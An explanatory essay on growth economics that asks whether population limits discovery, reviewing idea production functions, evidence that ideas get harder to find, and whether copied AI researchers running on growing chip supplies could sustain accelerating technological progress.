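# AI Researchers and the Population Limit on Discovery: Can Automated Research Sustain Accelerating Growth?

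## Why would economic growth depend on the number of people?

Economic growth is the rise in what an economy produces. Economists who study the long run mostly look at output per person, since that determines how well people can live. In the United States, it has risen by about 2% a year for some 150 years. Part of the rise comes from longer schooling and from a larger share of the population holding jobs. Most of it comes from technology in the broad sense, which includes any knowledge that helps people produce more with the same work and equipment. The usual measure of technology is total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined.

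In one family of growth theories, better technology comes from people who look for new ideas. In most of these theories, growth in living standards depends on population growth. AI is relevant because software that does research could multiply without an increase in the human population.

### Ideas and objects

The theory starts from a difference between ideas and ordinary goods. An ordinary good such as petrol is rival, because once one driver burns a gallon, nobody else can burn it. Any number of people can use an idea at once without using it up, so economists call ideas nonrival. Paul Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) built a model of growth on this difference, and the work later won him a Nobel prize.

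In *Paul Romer*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2019) retells one of Romer's favourite examples, oral rehydration therapy. Millions of children in poor countries used to die of diarrhoea, partly because parents withheld fluids from a sick child. A few cheap minerals and salts and a little sugar, dissolved in water in the right proportions, make a drink that saves the child. Each dose uses up salt and water, which are rival goods, but the recipe is nonrival, so any number of people can use it without making it scarcer.

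Skills are rival too. Romer's example is the ability to add. It is in one person's head, that person can be in only one place at a time, and teaching a second person takes as much effort as teaching the first. The skill is lost when the person dies, whereas a design or a theorem remains.

Because ideas are nonrival, a firm can double its output by doubling only its rival inputs, such as factories and workers. Doubling the ideas as well must therefore more than double output, which economists call increasing returns to scale. In an example of Romer's, engineers spend 10,000 hours designing a 20-megabyte disk drive, and one factory with 100 workers then makes 100,000 drives a year. To double its output, the firm builds a second factory and hires another 100 workers, but it doesn't need to design the drive again. If the engineers had instead spent 20,000 hours and designed a 30-megabyte drive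 that the same two factories could make, the firm would have doubled all its inputs, including design work, and tripled the storage it produces.

Income per person depends on the amount of capital per person, but on the total stock of ideas. A computer makes one worker more productive, so a million workers need a million computers, but someone has to write the first spreadsheet program only once. In a simple model from Jones (2021), *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, output equals A × L, where A is the stock of ideas and L is the number of people making goods. (Jones allows a more general power of A. Setting the power to 1 makes A the same as TFP in this simple economy.) Dividing output by the population gives income per person as A times the share of people who make goods, a formula that includes the total stock of ideas but not the size of the population.

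The number of people matters for growth because people produce A, the stock of ideas. Hiring more car workers produces more cars but not more cars per worker, whereas hiring more researchers produces more ideas, all of which everyone can use.

Ideas are still costly to produce. In Romer's model, firms search for them because a patent or a secret lets the owner temporarily charge more than the cost of manufacture. Other inventors can still read the patent and learn from it, so knowledge accumulates for researchers in general.

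### The idea production function

The idea production function is an equation that gives the rate of new discoveries from the amount of research and the stock of existing knowledge:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

The left side is how much technology improves in a year. On the right, R is research effort, which one can think of as the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that sets how much improvement a given effort produces.

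The exponent λ measures how much researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of discovery. If λ is 0.75, doubling them multiplies the rate by only 1.68, because people working at the same time often pursue the same result.

The last term, A^(1−β), carries the effect of past discoveries on present ones, and that effect could go either way. Old results are tools for finding new ones. Old results are also the ones that were easiest to find. The parameter β, idea difficulty, nets these out: it measures how fast research gets less productive as technology advances. (Many papers write φ for 1 − β.) Its meaning is clearer after dividing both sides by A, which turns the yearly improvement into a growth rate:

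g = δ R^λ A^(−β)

If R is fixed and β is above 0, the growth rate g falls as A rises, so the same number of researchers achieve a smaller percentage improvement every year. Their absolute additions can still grow. With β at 0.5, for example, each researcher adds more to the stock than a predecessor did, but the stock has grown proportionally more. The absolute additions shrink only when β exceeds 1.

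The steady growth rate follows in a few lines. For g to stay constant, the right side of the equation must stay constant, which means R^λ and A^β have to grow at the same pace. If research effort grows at rate n, then R^λ grows at λn. If technology grows at rate g, then A^β grows at βg. Setting the two equal gives

g = λn/β

The economy also tends towards this rate. When technology grows faster than λn/β, A^β grows faster than R^λ and growth slows; when technology grows more slowly than that, growth speeds up.

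If research effort grows 4% a year, with λ = 1 and β = 3.1, technology grows at 4%/3.1, or about 1.3% a year. (Jones reports a β of about 3 for the US economy when λ is 1.) The number of researchers doubles every 17 years and the level of technology every 54. Research effort has to rise 8.6-fold (2 to the power 3.1) for each doubling of technology. If research effort grew by 1% a year instead, technology would eventually grow by 0.3% a year.

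δ does not appear in the result, so permanently doubling every researcher's productivity does not change the long-run growth rate. Neither does permanently doubling the share of people who do research. Only continued growth in research effort sustains growth in technology. This is the core of semi-endogenous growth theory.

The equation applies to the world as a whole, or at least to the group of countries that share ideas. Jones does not expect Ghana's faster population growth to make its economy grow faster than China's, or Germany's larger population to make it richer than Luxembourg, because all four countries use ideas from around the world.

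### Romer's fixed staff and Jones's growing one

Romer's 1990 model is the special case in which λ is 1 and β is 0. The growth rate is then δR, so a fixed number of researchers raises technology by the same percentage every year forever. Romer reasoned that an engineer today may have no more schooling than one a century ago but gets more done by drawing on a hundred years of additional designs. That is hard to dispute, but the model depends on the stronger claim that the engineer's output rises in exact proportion to the stock of designs. Romer acknowledged that unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He saw no sign in recent history that research opportunities were diminishing, and he left the question to evidence.

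Romer also measured R by human capital (years of education and training) and argued that a large population alone would not produce growth. In these theories, the "number of people" always means the number who can contribute ideas.

With β at 0, technology's growth rate is proportional to R, so if the number of researchers rises by 4% each year, the growth rate also rises by 4% each year. A growth rate that starts at 1.3% would reach about 70% within a century. Jones (1995) pointed out that the record of the industrial economies contradicts this prediction, since research had expanded greatly while growth rates had not. He proposed modifying Romer's model in a way that amounts to letting β be greater than 0. The modified model fits the data and ties long-run growth to population growth. It also implies that a research subsidy can make a country richer but cannot permanently raise its growth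 rate, a conclusion many economists disliked.

In the late 1990s, several economists proposed models in which growth continues without population growth and does not take off when population rises. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, compares these models with the earlier ones. They assume that a larger population brings a larger variety of products. If the number of product lines rises exactly in step with population, the number of researchers per line stays constant, and each line can grow as in Romer's model. This result requires two exact conditions: β must equal 0 within each line, and product variety must be strictly proportional to population. If variety grows more slowly than population, the runaway growth returns. If it grows faster, long-run growth depends on population again. Jones later added that evidence from individual firms and products points to a β above 0 within lines too, which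 counts against these models.

One could also make the charge of convenient exactness against Jones. His model, too, needs something that grows in proportion to its own size to give steady exponential growth, and he has only moved that property from ideas to people. He answers that people, like dividing cells, reproduce in proportion to their number, whereas nobody has found a comparable reason for ideas to do so. This seems right, but it justifies only the form of the equation for population and doesn't show that the growth rate in it will stay positive.

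### Three things "more growth" can mean

People who say that some change will bring more growth may have quite different outcomes in mind, and the worked example can separate them.

The mildest effect is a higher level of technology. If the research staff doubles overnight and then grows at 4% a year as before, technology growth jumps from 1.3% to 2.6%, then falls back toward 1.3%, closing half the gap in about ten years. Technology ends up 25% more advanced than it would have been, but grows at its old rate. A larger effect is a permanently higher growth rate. If growth in research effort rose permanently from 4% to 8% a year, technology growth would settle at 2.6%, and the lead over the old path would keep widening. In accelerating growth, the growth rate keeps rising, as in Romer's model with an expanding research staff. The extreme form is a growth explosion, in which output in the model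 reaches infinity at a finite date. A negative β would produce one even with a fixed staff, since each discovery would make the next percentage gain easier.

A rise in the level of income can look like a rise in its long-run growth rate for a very long time. Jones's 2021 article breaks down the 2% annual growth in US income per person since the 1950s. Rising education accounts for about 0.5 percentage points, a larger employed share of the population for 0.2, better use of people's talents as discrimination declined for 0.3, and a growing share of people in research for 0.7. Population growth, the only lasting source in the model, contributes 0.3. Jones calls these back-of-the-envelope estimates, and the split between research share and population growth depends on the strength of increasing returns he assumes. Still, roughly 80% of the growth came from sources that must run out, because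 lifespan limits years of schooling and the share of people doing research cannot exceed 100%.

### When population stops growing

Steady growth in living standards needs a steadily growing number of researchers, and in the long run that number cannot grow faster than the population.

World population may not grow for much longer. The United Nations projected in 2024 that it would peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. In August 2026 the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick put the peak at 9 billion in 2056, according to a Chinese news report on their paper, 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026). They estimate that world fertility in 2026 is about 2.2 births per woman or lower, which is close to, and may already be below, the level needed for each generation to replace the last.

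If the population and the number of researchers stay constant, discovery slows but does not stop. In the worked example, the growth rate of technology halves within 25 years and falls to about 0.3% after a century. Technology still improves without limit, but the first doubling takes about 190 years instead of 54, and the second takes about 1,600 years more.

A shrinking population is a different case, and Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, works it out. Most growth models had assumed a constant or growing population. Jones observes that in rich countries women already have fewer than two children on average, and that nothing obliges fertility to settle at the replacement level. He lets the population fall at a constant rate η. In the version with β above 0, technology starts at A₀ with growth rate g₀ and approaches a ceiling:

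A* = A₀ (1 + βg₀/(λη))^(1/β)

Jones calls this the Empty Planet result, in which living standards level off while the population shrinks towards zero. If technology is growing by 1% a year when the population starts to fall by 1% a year, and β is about 3, income per person eventually levels off about 60% above its starting point. With stronger duplication (λ = 0.75) and a β of about 2, which fit the evidence about equally well, the figure is about 90%.

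Under Romer's assumption that β is 0, income still has a ceiling, though a higher one, at about 2.7 times its initial level. So the dispute over β, which is decisive when the number of researchers is constant, matters much less when that number falls.

The reason is easiest to see when λ is 1. If a research staff shrinks by 1% a year forever, it will supply only as many researcher-years in total as today's staff would supply in a century at its current size. Future discoveries are limited to what that finite amount of work can produce.

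Jones also considers an economy in which parents choose how many children to have. Governments could then encourage larger families, and if they act early enough, population and living standards can both return to sustained growth. If they wait too long, the population keeps declining even under the policy that is best for society by Jones's measure. Moving more people into research raises the ceiling on technology, but growth still slows toward zero. In the example with β at 3, doubling the research staff on the first day raises the ceiling from about 60% above today's technology to about 90% above it.

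## Is the number of people really what limits discovery?

If people produce ideas, larger populations should have advanced faster. If ideas also get harder to find, steady progress should have taken more and more researchers. Economists have checked both predictions against the historical record.

### A million years of population growth

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, uses population itself as the measure of technology. Before the industrial era, on this view, better technology did not make people richer for long. It let the land feed more people, and their numbers rose until income fell back to the level at which population was stable. A growing population therefore indicates improving technology. Kremer also assumes that each person's chance of inventing something does not depend on how many other people there are, so that technology's growth rate is proportional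 to the number of people. Together the assumptions make a loop, in which more people invent more and the inventions feed more people:

growth rate of population = k × population

In ordinary exponential growth, the growth rate stays the same as the population gets larger. Here it doubles whenever the population doubles.

Kremer compares this equation with estimates of world population from a million years ago to 1990. Population grew by less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BC, by 0.037% a year from then to the year 1, by 0.073% a year from then to 1600, and by about 2% a year in the 1960s. Each additional billion people was associated with roughly half a percentage point more annual growth. Population size accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates, or 62% when longer periods get more weight. The equation implies that population becomes infinite at a finite date, which three engineers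 calculated in 1960, presumably in jest, as Friday 13 November 2026. The relationship failed after the 1960s, when growth slowed because richer families had fewer children.

Such a correlation is weak evidence by itself, because anything that made technology accelerate would also have made population accelerate. Kremer therefore looks at regions that lost contact with each other when the ice age ended and rising seas covered the land bridges. If population drives technology, the larger regions, which began with more people, should have advanced further. By 1500 the Old World had about 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and mainland Australia 0.026. Tasmania's density was similar to Australia's, but its people lacked the boomerang, the spear-thrower and the means of making fire. The last inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier. The five regions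 rank in the same order by technology as by land area, which would happen by chance once in 120 times.

Five regions is a small sample. A larger landmass also has more plants and animals to domesticate, so land could matter for reasons other than the number of inventors. When Kremer fits the model to the Old World's density, it predicts about 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas, a sixth of the actual figure. The fit also requires a value of k about six times the one in the population data. The population figures before 200 BC are rough estimates based on archaeology.

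The long historical record also gives little support for a high β (idea difficulty). Kremer's simple model sets β to 0. In a more general version, population growth is proportional to population raised to the power 1 − sβ, where s is the share of income that goes to land. Kremer's estimates of that power range from 0.9 to 1.4, which suggests a β close to 0, though he warns that they are imprecise. With the β of 3 that fits the modern United States, the power would be 0.7 if land earned a tenth of income and zero if it earned a third, in which case growth would not have accelerated. Kremer's evidence therefore supports the idea that more people make more discoveries, but evidence that discoveries get harder has to come from elsewhere.

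### Eighteen times as many researchers for the same progress

The best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which defines research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by the effective number of researchers. For the whole US economy, the paper estimates the effective number of researchers by dividing spending on research, software and other creative work by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. This gives the number of highly educated workers the money could hire, so higher salaries alone don't count as more research.

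By this measure, US research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3% a year, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. The increase in effort accounts for most of this fall, because it would have cut growth per researcher by a factor of 23 even if TFP growth had stayed constant. The remaining factor of less than two comes from the slowdown in TFP growth.

National totals could mislead if the additional researchers worked on new kinds of products while research on each product remained as productive as ever. Bloom and colleagues therefore study individual fields where they can measure both progress and effort. Their clearest case is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. That pace, equal to growth of about 35% a year, held for decades, but by the 2010s maintaining it took more than 18 times as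 many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity in chips fell by 6.8% a year. It fell by about 5% a year in research on crop yields, and at a similar rate in medical research on cancer and heart disease. It also fell in more than 85% of the publicly listed firms sampled, by an average of about 10% a year.

These rates depend partly on how fast each technology improved, so they don't directly show how fast ideas get harder to find. Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy as a whole, but chips also improved far faster. When technology grows at a steady rate and λ is 1, β equals the growth rate of research effort divided by the growth rate of technology. For chips, this is about 7% divided by 35%, or 0.2. Jones gives a β of about 3 for the whole economy and 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans. With a β of 0.2, each doubling of chip density needs 15% more researchers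 than the last, so 21 doublings multiply the research staff by 18. With a β of 3, each doubling would need eight times as many researchers as the last. β is above 0 almost everywhere economists have measured it, but it varies too much between fields for one number to describe research as a whole.

In these studies, an "idea" is a percentage improvement. A researcher who adds the same number of transistors to a chip as a predecessor did counts as less productive, because the chip already held more and the addition is a smaller percentage of the total. Bloom and colleagues remark that a more accurate title for their paper might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

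The measurements also cannot show why productivity fell. In the idea production function, a fall could come from the growing stock of knowledge, whose effect β measures, or from a decline in δ, the constant for how much a given effort achieves. The entrepreneur Patrick Collison has suggested that red tape and changes in culture made researchers less effective. Reforms could reverse such a decline, and growth could then speed up for a time without more researchers. Research may also have drawn in less talented people as it expanded. But chips, crops and medicine have different institutions and kinds of researchers, so a decline in all of them is easier to explain by something common to research itself.

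### How much growth came from population

As the previous section mentioned, population growth accounts for only about a fifth of the growth in US income per person since the 1950s. Jones arrives at that share by subtraction. From growth of 2% a year, he takes away the contributions of longer schooling, a larger employed share of the population and better use of talent, which leaves one percentage point for new ideas. (For schooling, he multiplies a rise of almost a year per decade by the 5–7% that each year of school adds to a worker's output.)

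Dividing that point between a larger population and a larger share of people in research requires an estimate of λ/β, the percentage by which technology eventually rises when the number of researchers rises by 1%. Jones uses one-third. A labour force growing by 1% a year then contributes a third of a point, and the growing share of researchers contributes two-thirds. The estimate of λ/β is the weakest step, and Jones acknowledges that the data do not settle its value. One study of Germans who fled west after the Second World War estimates the equivalent figure at 0.89. With that value, population growth would explain nearly half of US growth instead of a fifth. Jones suspects that such regional estimates are too high for a whole economy, because some of what one region gains comes from another.

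Longer schooling, another source of growth, may already have run out. Americans born in the 1970s got almost 14 years of schooling, about twice as much as those born in the 1880s, but later generations have not got more. Jones calculates that if population growth of 1% were the only source left, income per person would grow by 0.3% a year instead of 2%.

Better researchers could in principle substitute for more researchers, but to sustain growth, their skill would have to keep rising by a constant percentage forever. Someone whose parents had twice as much education would need to learn twice as much in each hour of school, and Jones finds essentially no evidence that this happens. More schooling raises the quality of researchers once, and its effect on growth then fades.

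### Talent that research has not used

There are probably fewer than 10 million full-time researchers in the world, or one or two in every thousand people. The United States, western Europe and Japan together have about a billion people, and China and India each have at least as many. Many people in China and India who could have become inventors never had the education or opportunity. Jones considers what would happen if development in these two countries and elsewhere multiplied the number of researchers by three or seven. With λ/β at one-third, technology would end up 44% or 91% more advanced than otherwise. If half that gain came within a century, it would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth.

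Rich countries also miss talent at home. Women made up less than 3% of US inventors in 1976 and still less than 12% in 2016. Jones cites an estimate that removing the barriers could add up to 0.3 percentage points to annual growth over the next century. Children who grow up around inventors are more likely to become inventors, but girls and children from poor neighbourhoods have less of that exposure even when their maths scores are just as good.

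These gains are large compared with the 0.3% a year that population growth alone would support. They would also require no new technology, and some are already happening. Research employment in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, grew 4.1% a year before 2003 but only 2.8% a year afterwards. With China and Russia included, growth slowed only from 3.2% to 3.0%, mainly because China hired so many researchers. It is unclear how much of that hiring advanced the world's technology and how much helped China catch up.

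Still, each of these groups can join the research workforce only once. Even a sevenfold increase is much smaller than the 23-fold increase in US research effort since the 1930s, which did not raise the growth rate.

### Patents per research dollar

Bloom and colleagues infer the output of ideas from growth, so their method counts anything that holds growth back as a failure of research. A 2025 essay in the magazine Asterisk gives the example of farmers who don't buy an improved seed, perhaps because they haven't heard of it or think it too risky. Yields would stagnate, and seed research would look unproductive even if it was going well.

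In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by studying the step from research spending to patents separately from the step from patents to growth. They matched US patents to census records of almost all private businesses with employees, starting in 1977. By the 2010s, firms were getting about 1.5 times as many patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar as in the late 1970s. The ratio fell slightly among publicly traded companies, so studies limited to them would miss the rise. A 10% increase in a firm's research spending was associated with about 2.5% more patents at the start of the period and 4.6% more at the end.

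The additional patents do not seem trivial. Fort and colleagues also count breakthrough patents, whose wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. These surged with personal computers and the internet and then fell back, but firms still produced more of them per research dollar at the end of the period than at the start. The link between patents and growth did not weaken either. In the late 1970s, a firm whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster over five years had 1.2 points more growth in sales per worker. By 2012–2017, the figure was 3.7 points.

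The part of firms' growth that their own patents do not explain declined from the early 1990s on. Fort and colleagues do not identify the cause, but they suspect that firms now benefit less from each other's ideas. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, published by the Economic Innovation Group, a policy institute that employs one of Fort's co-authors, adds an ageing population, regulation and lobbying by established firms as possible causes. Asterisk cites evidence that less productive firms have gained market share from more productive ones. If causes like these explain the slowdown, adding researchers would not remove them, and the Economic Innovation Group draws that conclusion about AI researchers in particular.

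Jones had already warned that changes in law and policy make a patent from 1980 hard to compare with one from 2020, and that most firms never patent. Fort and colleagues answer that if patents had become less valuable, their link to growth should have weakened, and it did not. This is a fair answer for patented ideas, but it doesn't cover ideas that firms don't patent. Their estimates are also correlations, which may partly reflect firms spending more on research when they see good opportunities.

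A more basic difficulty is that Bloom and colleagues measure how many researchers it takes to improve technology by 1%, while Fort and colleagues measure how many patents a dollar buys. Both results can be right. Suppose β is 0.5 for the stock of patents and the stock grows 2.25-fold. Each researcher then produces 1.5 times as many patents as before, but a 1% increase in the stock takes 1.5 times as many researchers. If a 1% larger stock of patents also raises TFP by only a sixth of 1%, a β of 0.5 for patents becomes a β of 3 for TFP. Neither team tests this explanation, but it shows that a rise in patents per dollar is compatible with even the high β that Bloom and colleagues find for the whole economy.

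Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, find a similar pattern in US manufacturing between 1976 and 2018. Over that period, firms gained more productivity from each extra dollar of research, but the results also seem to have become obsolete sooner as competition over technology intensified. So the returns to a firm's research can rise without the whole economy growing faster.

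### More products instead of faster progress

In the late 1990s, Alwyn Young, Peter Howitt, Pietro Peretto and others offered another explanation for why growth did not rise with research. In their models, which economists call second-wave endogenous models, a larger population spreads its researchers over more products. When the population stops growing, the number of products stops increasing and growth slows, but only to a lower steady rate, because a constant number of researchers can keep improving the existing products.

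Field-by-field evidence of falling research productivity does not settle the case against second-wave endogenous growth models, as the economist Philip Trammell explains in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*. Research on any one product may get harder, as Bloom and colleagues found, but entrepreneurs may then replace that product with a new one that still has room for improvement. A study that follows corn yields or chip density for 50 years would show the decline in research productivity but would not capture these replacements.

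Trammell has found a different problem with these models. Suppose 1,000 researchers are spread evenly over 100 products, and each product improves by 2% a year. If a product's rate of improvement is proportional to the number of people working on it, the same researchers could concentrate on ten products and improve each by 20% a year. Consumers would lose variety, but in most of these models a large enough quantity of the remaining goods makes up for that. Narrowing the range further would speed up growth without limit. Any country or large firm could have done this at any time, and it seems unlikely that they all overlooked it.

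Trammell finds that only Young's model avoids this conclusion, by assuming that additional researchers on the same product soon contribute almost nothing. Trammell guesses that ideas getting harder to find explains most of the long decline in progress per researcher, but not all of it, and that the second-wave view has too many supporters among growth theorists to dismiss. This position seems reasonable, because the evidence for a β above 0 is broad, but none of it rules out that part of the research effort went into variety.

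### When the limit would bite

If β is above 0, population limits growth long before the world runs out of potential researchers, because growth starts to slow as soon as research effort grows more slowly. Research effort is already growing more slowly in rich countries. US research employment grew by 3.4% a year from 1981 to 2003 and by 2.1% a year from 2003 to 2018. If that slowdown lasts, Jones's model implies that long-run growth will be 38% lower. With β at 3, about half of that drop would take one or two decades.

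A peak in world population would not by itself stop research from growing, because the share of people who do research is so small that it could rise for a long time. The United Nations expects the population to peak in the mid-2080s at about 10.3 billion, while some economists expect the peak around 2056. If the number of researchers started at 10 million and grew by 3% a year, it would take about 80 years to reach 1% of a population of 10.3 billion, and nearly 160 years to reach 10%. Once the population began to shrink by 1% a year, the share would have to rise by about 4% a year to keep the number of researchers growing by 3%, and each country would have to find those researchers among fewer young workers.

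## What takes the place of population when the researchers are software?

Human skills are rival because each person has to learn them separately. A company may spend months training an AI model, but it can then copy the resulting file of numbers at almost no cost, and every copy has all the abilities of the original. A skill that software has learned is therefore nonrival, like a recipe, although the computer chips that run the copies are still rival.

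### Chips times work per chip

The number of AI researchers depends on two quantities:

AI workforce = number of chips × work per chip

This product is a form of effective compute. Work per chip rises when better software does the same task with less calculation.

Human research effort that grows by 4% a year doubles in a little under 18 years. If a company buys no new chips, but better software raises the work it gets from each chip 2.5-fold a year, its AI workforce doubles in about nine months. After ten years, the human research effort is 1.5 times its original size and the AI workforce is about 9,500 times. If the number of chips also grows 2.5-fold a year, the AI workforce doubles every four and a half months.

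This growth makes little difference at first. If AI does 1% as much research as people do, a 2.5-fold increase adds only 1.5% to the total. Five years later AI does about as much as people, and the next 2.5-fold increase raises the total by about 75% in one year.

The number of chips has been growing at about this pace. According to the research group Epoch AI, the computing power that chip makers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

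### Output buys machines but not people

Kremer's loop between population and ideas broke when richer families began to have fewer children. In rich countries today, higher output doesn't lead to more people, but it can pay for more machines. An economy that doubles its output and saves the same share can build twice as many machines a year.

In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) build their review of growth models on the difference between capital, which accumulates with output, and labour, which does not. Software that could do a researcher's whole job would be labour that accumulates. More output would buy more chips, the chips would run more software researchers, and their ideas would raise output again. Each round could also be quick. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years,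 whereas a new human researcher takes about 25 years to raise and educate.

Using the gains from research to expand AI research capacity does not guarantee accelerating growth, because ideas also get harder to find with each round. The next section derives the condition under which growth accelerates.

### How many researchers could today's chips run?

One way to count AI workers is to divide the computing power of the available chips by that of a human brain, which by one estimate performs about 10^15 calculations a second. Trammell and Korinek do this for the world's Nvidia chips. They find that if software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the chips in place in early 2026 could run about 10 million researchers, roughly as many as there are people doing research. That capacity has doubled about every ten months for six years.

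Another method looks at what current models do. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates that in 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute produces about 240,000 tokens in a working day, so by that standard the model did the work of 80 million people. But on software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens, which lowers the figure to between 2.4 and 24 million. Epoch AI combines these two methods to estimate 7 million workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to 300 million. The brain method gives only about 100,000 for the same chips.

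The 7 million figure covers only tasks that AI could already do. Software that can do nine-tenths of a job is not equivalent to nine-tenths of an employee if the last tenth is essential. Still, the disagreement between the methods matters less than it seems to, because if the workforce grows 2.5-fold a year, a 70-fold difference in the starting number changes when it reaches any given size by less than five years.

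### Three centuries of progress in a decade

The best-known calculation of what such a workforce might achieve is in MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers needed to do the same work, and estimate that this effort is growing at least 25-fold a year. A factor of 10 comes from more work per chip and a factor of 2.5 from more chips.

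The factor for chips agrees with the latest sales data. The factor for work per chip is less certain. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the price of running a model with a given score on a general-knowledge test fell about 500-fold in less than three years. Some of that fall came from cheaper chips, and some may have come from thinner profit margins, neither of which gets more work out of a given chip. But Epoch AI finds that the cost of a fixed level of performance has fallen by 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level, so a factor of 10 is near the bottom of the range.

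They also argue from effective training compute, which combines larger training runs with better algorithms and grows about tenfold a year. They assume that the cost of running a model of a given ability falls by about the same factor. A footnote describes a less favourable conversion, in which halving that cost takes four times as much effective training compute. The cost would then fall by a factor of about 3 a year instead of 10, and research effort would grow 8-fold a year instead of 25-fold.

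MacAskill and Moorhouse say that AI effort is growing 600 times faster than human effort. That is the ratio of the annual growth rates, 2,400% and 4%. Doubling times are a fairer comparison, and AI effort doubles about 82 times as fast.

Their main result doesn't require such high growth rates. In their conservative case, AI research effort first catches up with human effort and then grows fivefold a year for a decade, as work per chip rises 2.5-fold a year and the number of chips doubles. With λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, values that fit the US record, they calculate that technology improves about 50-fold, which would take more than 300 years at the usual pace. Solving the idea production function exactly gives a smaller improvement of about 33-fold, or some 280 years of progress. Even if effort grew only 2.5-fold a year, the decade would produce about 125 years of progress.

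The arithmetic is therefore sound, and would hold even if growth were much slower than today's. It depends on AI contributing as much as human researchers from the start, on growth lasting ten years, and on research needing little besides thought. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that the need for experiments and equipment would slow progress, but doubt that it would prevent a century's worth of progress in a decade.

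### Chips, electricity and money

A chip running an AI researcher cannot serve a customer at the same time. OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between research and serving its roughly one billion users in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Much of the research half goes to training and experiments, so a company can run far fewer AI researchers than all its chips would support.

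Chip makers already struggle to meet demand. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) describes a supply chain with few alternatives at each step. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all advanced AI chips, three companies make most of the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that etch the finest patterns. Epoch AI found that in 2025 four chip designers took more than 90% of the world's supply of that memory and of the advanced packaging that joins it to the chip. AI companies therefore can't get much more of either by outbidding other industries, so they need new factories, which take years to build. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, concludes that chip production now limits how fast AI computing can expand.

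Electricity looks like a weaker limit. AI computing draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York state, and data centres' power demand has roughly doubled every year. If this continues, US AI data centres could need 100 gigawatts by 2030, close to the 120 gigawatts that US industry used on average in 2025. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, still expects supply to keep up. Power costs little compared with chips, so companies that can afford the chips can usually pay for new gas turbines.

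Money is a harder limit to overcome. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of world output, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The leading companies have been increasing their computing power about fourfold a year. Once they use most of the world's AI chips, maintaining that pace would require total spending to more than double every year, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

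The same problem affects MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative case. Doubling the number of chips every year for a decade means about 1,000 times as many. Computation per dollar has been doubling every 2.5 years, which would provide a 16-fold increase over the decade. Spending would have to rise 64-fold to make up the rest, reaching about $64 trillion a year, or more than half of what the world now produces. So the assumption about chips is not conservative unless the economy is already growing much faster. The century of progress could still happen without that assumption, since work per chip rising 2.5-fold a year would be enough, but it would then depend entirely on better software.

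Spending a rising share of output on chips, like employing a rising share of people in research, can sustain rapid growth for a while, but the share must eventually stop rising. After that, computing power can grow only as fast as the economy and the improvement in computation per dollar allow. This would still be fast by human standards, because at the current rate of improvement a constant budget buys twice as much computing power every 2.5 years. But the rate of improvement also depends on research, and Bloom and colleagues found that research on chips takes ever more people.

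### Do a million copies have a million ideas?

Copies of one model have the same training and habits, so if a million of them get the same problem, many may try the same approach. Human researchers also duplicate each other's work, and the estimates of λ from economic history already include that, so duplication among copies lowers λ only if it exceeds the human level. If λ for AI is half what MacAskill and Moorhouse assume and β is unchanged, their conservative case yields about 100 years of progress in a decade instead of 280.

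They also consider a more pessimistic possibility, suggested by Trammell, in which extra researchers take on work that is increasingly hard to do in parallel. Each tenfold increase in researchers then adds the same number of percentage points to the growth rate. Even if ideas never get harder to find, ten million times as much research effort raises technology growth from 1.5% a year to about 20%. The decade as a whole produces about 70 years of progress.

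Copies might duplicate each other's work less than people do. Ekerdt and Wu, whom both papers cite, argue that part of the apparent duplication among humans is really the result of research drawing in less able people as it expanded. MacAskill and Moorhouse put that part at around half. A company that expands its AI workforce can instead run more copies of its best model. Trammell and Korinek add that human brains can exchange information only very slowly, while AI systems could pool their work or combine into one larger system.

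Companies can also use the same chips to run fewer copies at higher speed, and speeding up a researcher does not add duplicated work. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the near future of AI, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed. None of these works measures λ for copies of a model, so the size of the effect remains a guess.

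More researchers may also be a poor substitute for better ones. In 1999, Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest chess player, beat tens of thousands of people who voted on each move, with four world-class players suggesting options. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the game in arguing that their estimates are too low, because developers can use efficiency gains to build smarter models instead of running more copies. They note that in some fields the best researchers, who can't be copied, are hundreds of times more productive than their peers.

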